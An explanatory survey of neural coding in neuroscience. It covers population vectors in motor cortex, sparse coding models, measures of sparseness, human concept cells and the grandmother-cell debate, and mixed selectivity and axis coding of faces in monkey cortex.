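The sum points at 30 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 10/17.32, although no cell prefers that direction. The most active cell prefers 0 degrees, so a rule that chose its preferred direction would be wrong by 30 degrees. The cells that slow down contribute as much as the cells that speed up. If the 90-degree cell died, the sum would be (17.32, 5), which points at about 16 degrees, so four cells are too few for a robust code.

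Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, analysed 475 cells and found that the population vector differed from the direction of movement by 14.6 degrees on average. In one example, it pointed in the direction of the movement 160 milliseconds before the arm started to move. The vector's variability fell as more cells were included, but levelled off at around 150 cells.

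The experimenters tried twelve ways of weighting the cells, which gave average errors from 9.8 to 34.9 degrees. The two that used firing rates without normalising them did worst. The population vector is a calculation that experimenters perform on recordings, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the nervous system does the same calculation. It works only because each cell has a known preferred direction, so every cell in this population code has a simple meaning, unlike the units in the networks Smolensky had in mind.

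### Face cells as a population

Faces were a more direct test of Barlow's view, since they are about as complex as the things his cardinal cells were supposed to represent. In *Sparse population coding of faces in the inferotemporal cortex*, Young and Yamane (1992) analysed two sets of monkey cells that respond to faces and found that the population carries the information. The cells' joint activity reflected the physical properties of the faces in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, and other aspects, such as their familiarity, in the neighbouring superior temporal polysensory area. The label "face cell" fits the cells in both regions, so it does not capture this difference.

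### Sparse coding as an objective

Young and Yamane described the population code for faces as sparse. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, investigated whether a preference for such codes could explain the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex. They described a small patch of a photograph, I, as a sum of basic patterns:

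I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Each φᵢ is one pattern from a set that researchers now often call a dictionary. The coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch, and it corresponds to the activity of one model neuron. Nobody chooses the patterns in advance. The program learns them by minimising

E = Σₓᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, adds up the squared differences between the patch and the sum of patterns, pixel by pixel, so it penalises any loss of information. The second term penalises activity. The constant λ sets the trade-off between error and sparseness, and σ sets the scale. Both terms are needed because the penalty alone would be lowest with every neuron silent, while the error alone would be equally low for any set of patterns that can reproduce every patch.

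For S(x), Olshausen and Field mainly used log(1 + x²), which gives a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread over many. For example, the coefficients 2 and 0 have the same sum of squares as √2 and √2, but if σ is 1, the penalty is log 5 (about 1.61) for the first pair and 2 log 3 (about 2.20) for the second. Two other choices of S gave similar results.

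Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns had become small stripes or edges, each confined to one part of the patch, at one angle and within a limited range of sizes. Simple cells have the same three properties, but their receptive fields are about twice as long as they are wide, compared with 1.3 times in the model. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds uncorrelated patterns with the greatest variance, mostly produced patterns spread across the whole patch, which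 resemble no known receptive fields in the cortex.

The main run had fewer patterns than pixels, but the method also allows an overcomplete dictionary, which has more patterns than the input has dimensions. Many sums can then reproduce the same patch, and the penalty favours one with few active neurons. Olshausen and Field (1997) explain in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that a neuron's activity is then no longer a simple weighted sum of its input. If two patterns overlap, the neuron whose pattern fits the patch better suppresses the other, which may stay inactive even though its pattern is partly present. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers later applied to language models, are trained to minimise a closely related formula.

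The two terms of E closely match the two demands of Barlow's second dogma, a complete representation and few active neurons. Olshausen and Field also borrowed his idea of a minimum-entropy code. If the neurons together carry the same information but each one's activity is more predictable, they are less redundant. In the model, the average entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The trained patterns also fit Barlow's third dogma, because they match combinations of pixels that regularly occur together in natural images.

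But the result is also a population code. We can recover the patch only by adding up the contributions of all the active neurons, much as we recover a movement's direction from the population vector. Each neuron's activity also depends on which others are active.

The experiment shows that sparseness and accurate reconstruction are enough to produce such receptive fields, but not that the brain develops them this way. Olshausen and Field expected that several other algorithms based on similar principles could produce the same patterns. Their model also didn't explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement, or how complex cells work.

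### Putting a number on sparseness

Sparse codes also matter for memory. Rolls and Treves (1990) found that in some simple networks they increase the number of independent associations that can be stored. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, extended this kind of analysis to neurons with graded firing rates. With such neurons it is no longer obvious what fraction are active, because a cell may fire strongly for one picture, moderately for ten and weakly for the rest. Their measure of sparseness handles this case:

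a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

where r is a cell's firing rate for each stimulus. If a cell fires at 10 spikes per second for one picture out of five and not at all for the others, the mean is 2 and the mean square is 20, so a = 4/20 = 0.2. If it fires equally for all five, a = 1. Lower values therefore mean a sparser code.

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, applied the measure to face cells in monkeys. They showed the animals 23 faces and 45 other images, and selected cells that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best other image. A strict grandmother cell, silent for all but one of the 68 images, would score 1/68, or about 0.015. The average score was 0.65. The cells are selective enough to be called face cells, but they are much closer to a fully distributed code than to a local one. On average, a cell provided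 0.4 bits of information about which of 20 faces the monkey was seeing. Identifying one face out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits, or about eleven such cells if their information simply added up.

The score depends on whether background firing counts as activity. Many cells fire spontaneously when there is nothing to see, and when Rolls and Tovee subtracted this background rate, the average score fell to 0.33. In the five-picture example, adding a background of 5 spikes per second changes the rates to 15, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises a from 0.2 to 0.75 although the cell's response to the pictures is the same. Rolls and Tovee put more weight on the higher average, which includes background firing, because every spike affects the cells that receive these signals. The score also depends on the stimuli. With the background subtracted, it was 0.33 across all the images but 0.60 across the faces alone,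 so the same cells look fairly selective in the first test and broadly tuned in the second.

Sparseness in a population also differs from selectivity in a single cell. If one cell in a group of ten responds equally to every picture and the other nine never respond, each picture activates only 10% of the population, but the active cell is not selective. Recordings show a milder form of this difference. In the inferotemporal cortex, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) found that one image often drove a few cells far more strongly than the rest, but a single cell rarely responded far more strongly to a few images than to the rest. They inferred that each cell responds to a feature simple enough to appear in many images, and that the population covers a very large number of different features.

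## Concept cells in the human brain, 2005 to 2026

The monkey face cells of the 1990s each responded to many faces. Their region sends signals to the medial temporal lobe, a group of structures deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortices. In 2005, researchers recording from this lobe in human patients reported cells that responded to many photographs of one actress. No cells recorded earlier had come closer to being grandmother cells, although the researchers denied that they had found one.

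### Electrodes in epilepsy patients

Most recordings from single human neurons come from people with severe epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes cure these patients by removing the area where the seizures start, but they have to find it first. If brain scans and scalp recordings don't locate it, they insert thin, flexible probes into several suspect areas, often in the medial temporal lobe, and wait for seizures. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and some patients volunteer for experiments in the meantime.

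*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the hollow probes used for these recordings. Each probe holds a bundle of nine wires that stick out 3 to 5 millimetres beyond its tip. Eight of the wires, each 40 micrometres wide, pick up spikes from nearby cells, and the ninth serves as a reference.

Patients need no training, and they can report what they recognised. But doctors place the electrodes only for medical reasons, and a session usually lasts about half an hour. Some of the tissue may also be diseased, though usually only a few of the chosen sites turn out to be involved in the seizures.

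### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In earlier recordings, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues had noticed one cell that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton and another that responded only to the Beatles. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), they searched for such cells systematically, recording from eight patients in 21 sessions.

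In the morning, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects in a screening session, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, in random order. To keep their attention on the pictures, patients pressed a key to indicate whether each one contained a human face. The team quickly worked out which pictures at least one unit had responded to. In a later testing session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. A typical testing session had about 89 pictures, showing 14 people or things.

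The team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were multi-units (groups of neighbouring cells whose spikes the software could not separate). A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and more than five standard deviations above its baseline. By this strict criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture. On average, each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

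The experimenters tested for invariance by measuring how well a unit's spike count separated pictures of one person from all the others. Suppose an observer sees only the spike count and guesses "Aniston" whenever it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold correctly identifies more pictures of Aniston but also causes more false alarms. The area under a plot of hits against false alarms for every threshold is the probability that a random picture of Aniston produces more spikes than a random picture of something else, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The team called a unit invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures.

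Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed (about 5% of all the units recorded), with a median area of 0.94. Thirty-eight of these responded to a particular person, six to a landmark, five to a kind of animal and two to a food.

The best known was a cell in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own, with an average of 4.85 spikes between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after the picture appeared. Before a picture appeared, it averaged only 0.02 spikes in 0.7 seconds. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt.

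A cell in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her masked as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people as Catwoman. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry". A face and a written name share no shape or colour, so the cell's response must have depended on what the patient knew. The patient with the Aniston cell also had a multi-unit that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. This patient believed that both buildings were the Sydney Opera House. But only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person or thing and also to its written name, and to no other name.

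The same group extended the test to speech in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). They used three pictures of each person or thing, its written name, and its name spoken by a computer. The Saddam Hussein cell comes from this experiment. Another cell, in the left hippocampus, responded to the television host Oprah Winfrey in all three forms, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Invariance across the senses increased from the lower to the higher structures of the medial temporal lobe. Other experimenters have since found that this invariance extends to smells. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana, and the word "banana".

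Experiments with ambiguous pictures support the idea that these responses depend on what the patient recognises. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes one that used blends of two familiar faces, such as Bob Marley's and Whoopi Goldberg's. A cell that had responded to Goldberg responded strongly to a blend when the patient recognised Goldberg, but not when the patient recognised Marley.

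Researchers came to call such neurons concept cells because their responses did not depend on the form of the stimulus. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each one represents a single concept, for three reasons. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. Six of those eight were multi-units, which might have combined two cells that each responded to one, but the other two were single cells. The team could also test only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knows, and they had found these cells too easily for each to represent only one of them.

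### How many cells per concept

The medial temporal lobe contains roughly a billion neurons. If exactly one of them represented Jennifer Aniston, a recording of 100 neurons would have a one in ten million chance of including it. Even if each of 100 pictures had its own cell, the chance of recording from at least one of those cells would be about one in 100,000. But experimenters find several responsive units in every session, so many cells must respond to each picture.

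In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. They defined sparseness, a, as the probability that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen stimulus, treating a response as all or nothing. (This differs from the measure that Rolls and Tovee applied to face cells, which uses graded firing rates.) Before seeing any data, they considered every value of a between 0 and 1 equally likely. If a cell responds to s out of S pictures, Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

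f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. The curve peaks at s/S, and its mean is (s + 1)/(S + 2). If a cell responds to one picture out of 100, the peak is at 1% and the mean is about 2%. If it responds to none, the peak is at zero but the mean is still about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out such a value. Silence in a single cell is therefore weak evidence, but silence in dozens of cells at once is much stronger. For this reason Waydo and colleagues calculated one curve for each session, using all the cells in it.

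Their data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. The curve averaged over the sessions had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. When they lowered the threshold for a response from five standard deviations above baseline to three, the mean rose to 1.2%. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

If every cell responds to 0.54% of stimuli, each stimulus activates 0.54% of the cells on average. With a billion neurons, that is about 5 million cells for a typical picture. At 0.23%, it is more than 2 million. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so at 0.54% each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. These figures imply a very sparse code, but one in which many cells respond to each concept and each cell responds to many concepts.

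The estimate may be too high, because experimenters choose pictures familiar to the patient, and these tend to produce more responses. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* also suggests that the hit rate for finding such cells seems too high. *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, by Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch in Scientific American, puts the upper limit at about a million cells per concept. They think the true number may be 10 or 100 times smaller, which would bring it near the 18,000 in Lettvin's story, but this guess goes well beyond what the recordings establish.

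Waydo and colleagues also considered the possibility that these cells keep track of things the person has encountered recently, in which case the relevant total might be a few hundred instead of tens of thousands. Each cell would then represent only one or a few of these things at a time, although a typical picture would still activate millions of cells. The 2009 experiments provide some support for this interpretation, because they showed that such responses can develop within a day or two. One cell responded to Quian Quiroga and other researchers whom the patient had got to know in hospital.

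### Cells that are nearly silent

Experimenters can study only the cells they detect. Waydo and colleagues note that a four-wire electrode in the hippocampus has 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode. Most of the others don't fire during the session. Up to two-thirds of the hippocampal cells that experimenters have isolated in anaesthetised rats stay silent when the animal is awake and moving.

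Even cells that do fire are easy to miss. Rey, Ison and colleagues describe a wire in the left hippocampus that picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Sorting the spikes by shape divided them into five clusters. One cluster, with 1% of the spikes, belonged to a cell that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal and was nearly silent the rest of the time. Before sorting, the other cells' spikes completely hid this response.

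If cells differ greatly in how often they respond, a single value for the sparseness, *a*, is misleading. Waydo and colleagues assumed that all cells in a session share the same value, but their published averages suggest this is wrong. A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures. At a sparseness of 0.54%, about 16 of the units should have responded to at least one picture, but on average only about 8 did. The number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction, so the responses were concentrated in fewer cells than expected.

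A model with two populations fits these averages better. The table compares the original assumption with two invented mixtures of active and nearly silent cells.

| Assumption | Units that respond to any picture | Pictures that drive any unit |
|---|---|---|
| All cells respond to 0.54% of pictures | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| 10% of cells respond to 4% of pictures, 90% to 0.1% | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| 20% of cells respond to 2.5% of pictures, 80% to 0.01% | 7.8 | 17.1 |
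| Recorded average | 7.9 | 16.4 |

The two mixtures fit about equally well but differ greatly in how selective the quiet cells are. For someone who recognises 10,000 things, each quiet cell responds to about ten of them in the first mixture and only one in the second, which practically makes it a grandmother cell. Experimenters would almost never see one of these cells respond, because 88 pictures would rarely include the right one. Nearly all the concept cells they reported would come from the more active minority. Using several pictures of the same person in one session could also concentrate responses in fewer cells, so the averages do not prove that there are two populations. Even so, they show that the figure of 50 to 150 things per cell may not describe a typical cell.

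*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (Collins and Jin, 2006) examined whether the 2005 data are compatible with grandmother cells. It found that, contrary to the usual view, a grandmother-cell code can store information efficiently, but only if other cells provide a distributed code of the input. Such a brain would use both kinds of code, as the mixtures above also suggest.

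### Related concepts and new associations

The day after finding the Aniston cell, the team tested it with many more pictures related to her. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker from *Star Wars* also responded to Yoda, and another responded to two basketball players. Kubska and Kamiński infer that the Aniston cell probably represented *Friends* rather than Aniston. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch point out that we can always defend the idea of a grandmother cell by giving the cell a broader concept, and that the question then becomes one of definition.

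They also report that when a concept cell responds to several things, those things tend to be closely related. The search method may exaggerate this pattern, because an experimenter who finds a cell that responds to Aniston and then shows the patient more pictures connected with her will find related responses more easily than unrelated ones.

A cell can also start responding to something new within one experiment. In a 2015 study described by Kubska and Kamiński, Matias Ison and colleagues looked for cells that responded to one picture but not to another. If a cell responded to Aniston but not to the Eiffel Tower, for example, they showed the patient a composite photograph of Aniston standing near the tower. After several presentations, the cell also responded to the Eiffel Tower alone. The study included 14 patients, according to PBS's *The "Jennifer Aniston" Neuron Could Help Scientists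 Decode Memory Formation*.

The result suggests how a brain might store an association. If the groups of cells for two concepts come to share some cells, activity in one group will tend to activate the other. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch argue that this works best with a sparse code, because a few shared cells are enough to link two small groups and the link interferes little with other memories. But the result also makes it harder to say what a single cell represents. If a cell stands for Aniston in the morning and for both Aniston and the Eiffel Tower in the afternoon, its meaning isn't fixed, and only the rest of the population can show which of the two is present.

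The location of these cells also suggests that their main function is memory. In 1953 a surgeon tried to stop the seizures of a patient known as H.M. by removing the hippocampus and adjoining regions on both sides of his brain. Afterwards H.M. could still recognise people and objects he had known before, but he could not form new lasting memories. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch therefore believe that their patient needed the Aniston cell to form new memories about Aniston, but not to recognise her. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues add that these neurons tend to carry little sensory detail. They think a full memory combines concept cells with cells elsewhere in the cortex that represent how the person or thing looks or sounds.

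### The dispute over localist codes

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that findings like these make grandmother cells plausible, and that psychologists had been too quick to adopt distributed models. He defined a localist code as one in which a neuron "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else (quoted in Roy, 2013, *An extension of the localist representation theory*). Bowers distinguished coding for a thing from responding to it. A neuron for one word may respond weakly to similar words, but the brain identifies the word only when the neuron's activity passes a threshold. By this definition, a cell's response to two people does not prove that it codes for both.

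In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had confused activity with knowledge. They used McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading, which has one unit for each word. The input *blur* activates the unit for *blur* strongly and the unit for *blue* to some extent, so activity in the model can look like a distributed code. The model is still localist because its knowledge of each word depends on that word's unit. Without the unit for *time*, it no longer treats *time* as a word, whatever its other units do. Recordings measure only activity, so a highly selective response cannot show that knowledge is local in this sense.

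Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli to which each cell responds, on Waydo's estimate, might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland showed by calculation that this cannot be right. If each cell represents exactly one thing, and cells are shared equally among U things, then the fraction of cells active for any one of them, the sparseness, is 1/U. A sparseness of 0.2% would mean that the subject knows only 500 things. This is a strong argument against an exclusive code in the cells that produced most of the responses, but a weaker one against an exclusive code in a large, nearly silent population, because Waydo's estimate assumes that all cells are alike.

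They then proposed two scales. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that are active for a given thing. Perplexity is the degree to which one neuron responds to unrelated things. A cell that responds to Aniston and Kudrow has low perplexity, while one that responds to Aniston and a kind of beetle would have high perplexity. A code can be both sparse and high in perplexity. In rats, for instance, hippocampal place cells fire only when the animal is in a particular spot, but the same cell may prefer different spots in two very similar enclosures. Plaut and McClelland denied that distributed models require dense activity or uninterpretable units. Networks learn whichever code suits the task, and tasks such as recognising words and faces, where similar inputs need different responses, lead to sparser codes.

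Their deeper objection was to the idea of "one thing". A grandmother is clearly one thing, but we see most objects only once, such as a particular slice of toast. A localist might assign one unit to toast in general, but people also notice differences between slices, some of which can matter. If the localist gives every remembered slice its own unit, many units must work together to recognise a new slice, so the knowledge is distributed.

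Bowers answered that the theory applies only to familiar things that a person can identify, a point he repeats in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. By his account, McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise, a unit for tulips in general is enough, and lower-level cells can represent how this one looks. Bowers also dismisses a 2017 experiment in which monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces, because no localist theory predicts a cell for a face the monkey does not know.

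This reply accounts for the toast, but it is a large concession. On Bowers's account, single cells identify familiar things, and everything else about a perception depends on a population of cells. Supporters of grandmother cells also disagree about what counts as a thing. Roy accepts a cell for a whole category, such as animals or houses, as a grandmother cell. In a comment on Bowers's post, a contributor to a journal issue that Bowers edited on the subject objected that a grandmother is one specific person, so a cell for any category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell.

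Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that the labels "distributed", "localist" and "grandmother-cell" are difficult to apply to real data. They regard these codes as parts of one continuum and recommend reporting a measure of sparseness instead. They also doubt that the whole brain uses one kind of code, since the evidence suggests distributed codes in the first sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones higher up. Experimenters can at least estimate sparseness, which makes this the most practical of the three positions, but it leaves out much of what the others were arguing about. For example, two cells can each respond to 0.5% of pictures, one to the cast of *Friends* and the other to a random assortment, and only the first has a meaning we could put into words.

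To test Bowers's version, experimenters would have to silence the cells that respond to one familiar thing, then check whether the person could still recognise that thing and whether they could still recognise others. The case of H.M. suggests that silencing concept cells in the hippocampus would leave recognition of familiar things largely intact. If the cells Bowers describes exist, they are therefore more likely to be in the visual cortex, where experimenters have recorded from far fewer human neurons.

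### Populations, stories and sleep

Later experiments examined what many of these cells represent together. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients, who saw 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. They trained a computer program to recognise a picture's category from the joint activity of the units. The program also succeeded with pictures it had not been trained on, so the population carries information about categories that a cell for one person or object would not provide alone. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons from 24 people and found that information about five categories was also spread across many neurons, although each neuron contributed only at certain moments.

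Memories of individual items may depend on fewer cells. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports signs of sparse coding only for items that people later remembered and that had raised a neuron's firing when first shown. Of the regions tested, only the hippocampus showed this effect. The same part of the brain could therefore hold a sparse code for particular items and a distributed code for their categories, much as one layer of the reading model is local for letters and distributed for words.

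*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, November 2026) examined how concept cells behave when a person learns a story. The researchers recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. In the morning, they screened 100 to 150 pictures, found up to 12 that at least one unit responded to, and made up a simple illustrated story from them. In the evening, the patients learned the story and recalled its items in order six times. The electrodes kept recording overnight, and the patients recalled the story again the next morning.

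In total, 339 units responded to at least one picture in the evening or the next morning, and 314 of them responded to exactly one. This is a fairly easy test of selectivity, because each story used at most 12 pictures. Of the 314, 86 also responded to the written name, and only these counted as concept cells. They made up 31 of the 98 single-picture units in the hippocampus and 40 of the 93 in the amygdala, but only 15 of the 123 in the parahippocampal cortex. Many parahippocampal cells that look just as selective when tested with pictures may therefore respond to something visual.

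In the five seconds before a picture appeared, while the patient was trying to recall the item, concept cells for that item in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more than they did during recall of other items. Parahippocampal cells showed no such increase. Nothing relevant was on the screen at the time, so the increased firing must have come from memory. The cells also kept their preferences in the new context, responding to their pictures and names before the patient had seen the story, after the patient had learned it, and the next morning.

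During slow-wave sleep, the deep stage that researchers associate with strengthening memories of facts and events, cells for the story's concepts became active again. They tended to fire together, especially during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. Their spikes were close enough in time to change the strength of connections between the cells, which fits the idea that sleep links concepts from the same memory. The memory of a story therefore involves several cells, even if each cell's meaning is clear.

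However, the cells' firing order during sleep did not match the order of events in the story. In rodents, firing sequences during rest do correspond to the order of places along a route. Niediek and colleagues attribute the difference to when the cells acquire their meanings. Before a rat enters a new enclosure, its place cells already tend to fire in certain sequences, and they can then come to represent neighbouring locations in a matching order. Human concept cells already represent particular people or objects before the story begins, so any existing firing sequence will not match a plot that the experimenters invented that day. The patients still recalled 94% of the items correctly the next morning, so their brains must have stored the order in some other way.

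## Mixed selectivity and neural manifolds

We can describe in words what a concept cell responds to, such as "the cast of *Friends*". In the parts of the brain that plan, decide and control movement, experimenters mostly found cells that they couldn't describe this way. After about 2010, many neuroscientists stopped looking for such descriptions. They began to treat the activity of a whole population as a single point in a space with one axis per neuron, and to study how that point moves.

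### Cells that fit no single label

In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) attribute the change partly to better instruments. New probes and electrode arrays record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, and software now does much of the spike sorting. Georgopoulos had recorded cells separately and added up their average responses to calculate the population vector, so he couldn't see what the population did during any single reach.

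The other reason was that many cells were hard to interpret one at a time. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describe how the activity of cells in the motor cortex correlated with both the path and speed of a movement and the forces in the muscles, and how these correlations changed from one situation to another. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, compared each unit's activity between tasks in three monkeys that performed several wrist and grasping tasks. The average correlation was 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks, so a label that fitted a cell in one task would be a poor guide to its activity in another.

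Some neurons respond to combinations of seemingly unrelated variables. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and answered by going to one of two ports. Most cells in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that combines information from several senses, responded to some combination of the rat's choice and the sense involved, and few responded to only one of them. Weighted sums of the whole population's activity could still recover both the choice and the sense.

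### What a mixed cell adds

A cell has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on several variables at once. A simple example shows why a brain could need such cells.

Suppose cell A fires when one statement is true and cell B fires when another is true. A third cell, the readout, should fire when exactly one of the statements is true. If the readout fires whenever a weighted sum of A and B exceeds a threshold, no choice of weights will work, because the sums for the two situations in which it should fire add up to the same total as the sums for the two in which it shouldn't. A network with only letter units had the same problem with *wig* and *leg*.

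If we add a cell C that fires only when both statements are true, the sum A + B − 2C, with a threshold of 0.5, gives the right answer every time.

| Statements that are true | A | B | C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the one for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the one for B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Plotting the activity of A against that of B puts the four situations at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Cell C adds a third dimension and lifts one corner out of the square's plane, so a plane can then separate the two pairs. There are 16 ways to divide four situations into those where a readout fires and those where it doesn't. A single readout can produce 14 of them from A and B alone, and all 16 once C is added.

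The mixing has to be nonlinear to expand what a linear readout can compute. A cell that fires at a rate of 2A + 3B depends on both statements, but any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of A and B.

The benefit grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables can combine in 1,024 ways, but ten cells that each code one variable span only ten dimensions. Nonlinear mixed cells can add hundreds more, and each new dimension lets a single readout draw more distinctions. However, these cells also weaken generalisation. If A and B are the only inputs, whatever a readout learns about A applies whether or not B is active. This no longer holds when a cell like C is added, because its response to A depends on B.

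In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this benefit in recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. Monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. Depending on the version of the task, they then either judged whether a second sequence matched or looked at the remembered objects in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two task versions gave 24 conditions.

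Many cells' responses depended on both the objects and the version of the task. Rigotti and colleagues then altered the recorded responses so that, on average, no cell distinguished the two versions, or one object from another. A linear readout of the population could still recover this information from the cells' responses to particular combinations of object and task version. They also estimated the number of dimensions in the population's activity by testing how many of the possible ways of dividing the conditions a linear readout could learn. The number was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made mistakes, although the activity still carried the identity of the objects. This links nonlinear mixing to success in the task, but it doesn't prove that the loss of dimensions caused the mistakes, since a lapse of attention could produce both.

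Researchers disagree about how common such cells are. Vaccari and colleagues consider them widespread in the cortex, but *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared numbers, and some prefrontal cells responded only to a number, only to its place in the order or only to the decision, while others had mixed selectivity.

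Vaccari and colleagues suggest that some apparently pure cells would turn out to be mixed if experimenters varied more things. That is plausible, but a cell that looks mixed may also be a pure cell for a variable nobody thought of. Cell C, for example, is mixed if we describe the world with the two original statements, but pure if we use the single statement "both are true". Whether a cell counts as mixed therefore depends on which variables the experimenter chose.

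### Face cells as axes

Face cells turned out to be an example of this. Earlier experimenters had found cells in the anterior medial face patch, a small region of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, that responded to only a few individuals, whatever the angle of the head. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) tested whether these cells coded for particular faces, as they appeared to.

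To describe faces as numbers, Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks, such as points along the outline of the eyes and mouth, on each of 200 photographs. The positions of these landmarks describe the face's shape. A computer then warped every photograph so that its landmarks moved to their average positions, which left only differences in appearance, such as skin tone and texture. Principal components analysis reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each, so a face became a point in a 50-dimensional space. Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 new faces from this space and recorded 205 cells in two monkeys, 99 in the anterior patch and 106 in patches further back.

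A simple rule described the cells well:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + c₀

Here r is the cell's firing rate, the f's are the face's 50 numbers, and the c's are fixed for each cell and define its preferred axis. An artificial neuron computes the same weighted sum before its nonlinearity. The firing rate shows how far along the cell's axis a face lies. On average, each cell's firing rate depended significantly on about six of the 50 dimensions. Cells in the anterior patch responded mostly to appearance, and cells further back responded mostly to shape.

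Because the rule is linear, Chang and Tsao could also work backwards from the cells' joint activity to the face the monkey had seen. They used regression to estimate all 50 numbers, then drew the face from those estimates. Among 40 candidate faces, the estimate was closest to the right one about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

The rule also predicts, surprisingly, that a cell responds equally to any two faces that differ only at right angles to its axis. Suppose there are only two dimensions and a cell's axis is (0.6, 0.8). Faces at (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both score 5 along that axis, so the cell responds equally to both. If the cell stood for one particular face, its response would instead fall off in every direction from that face.

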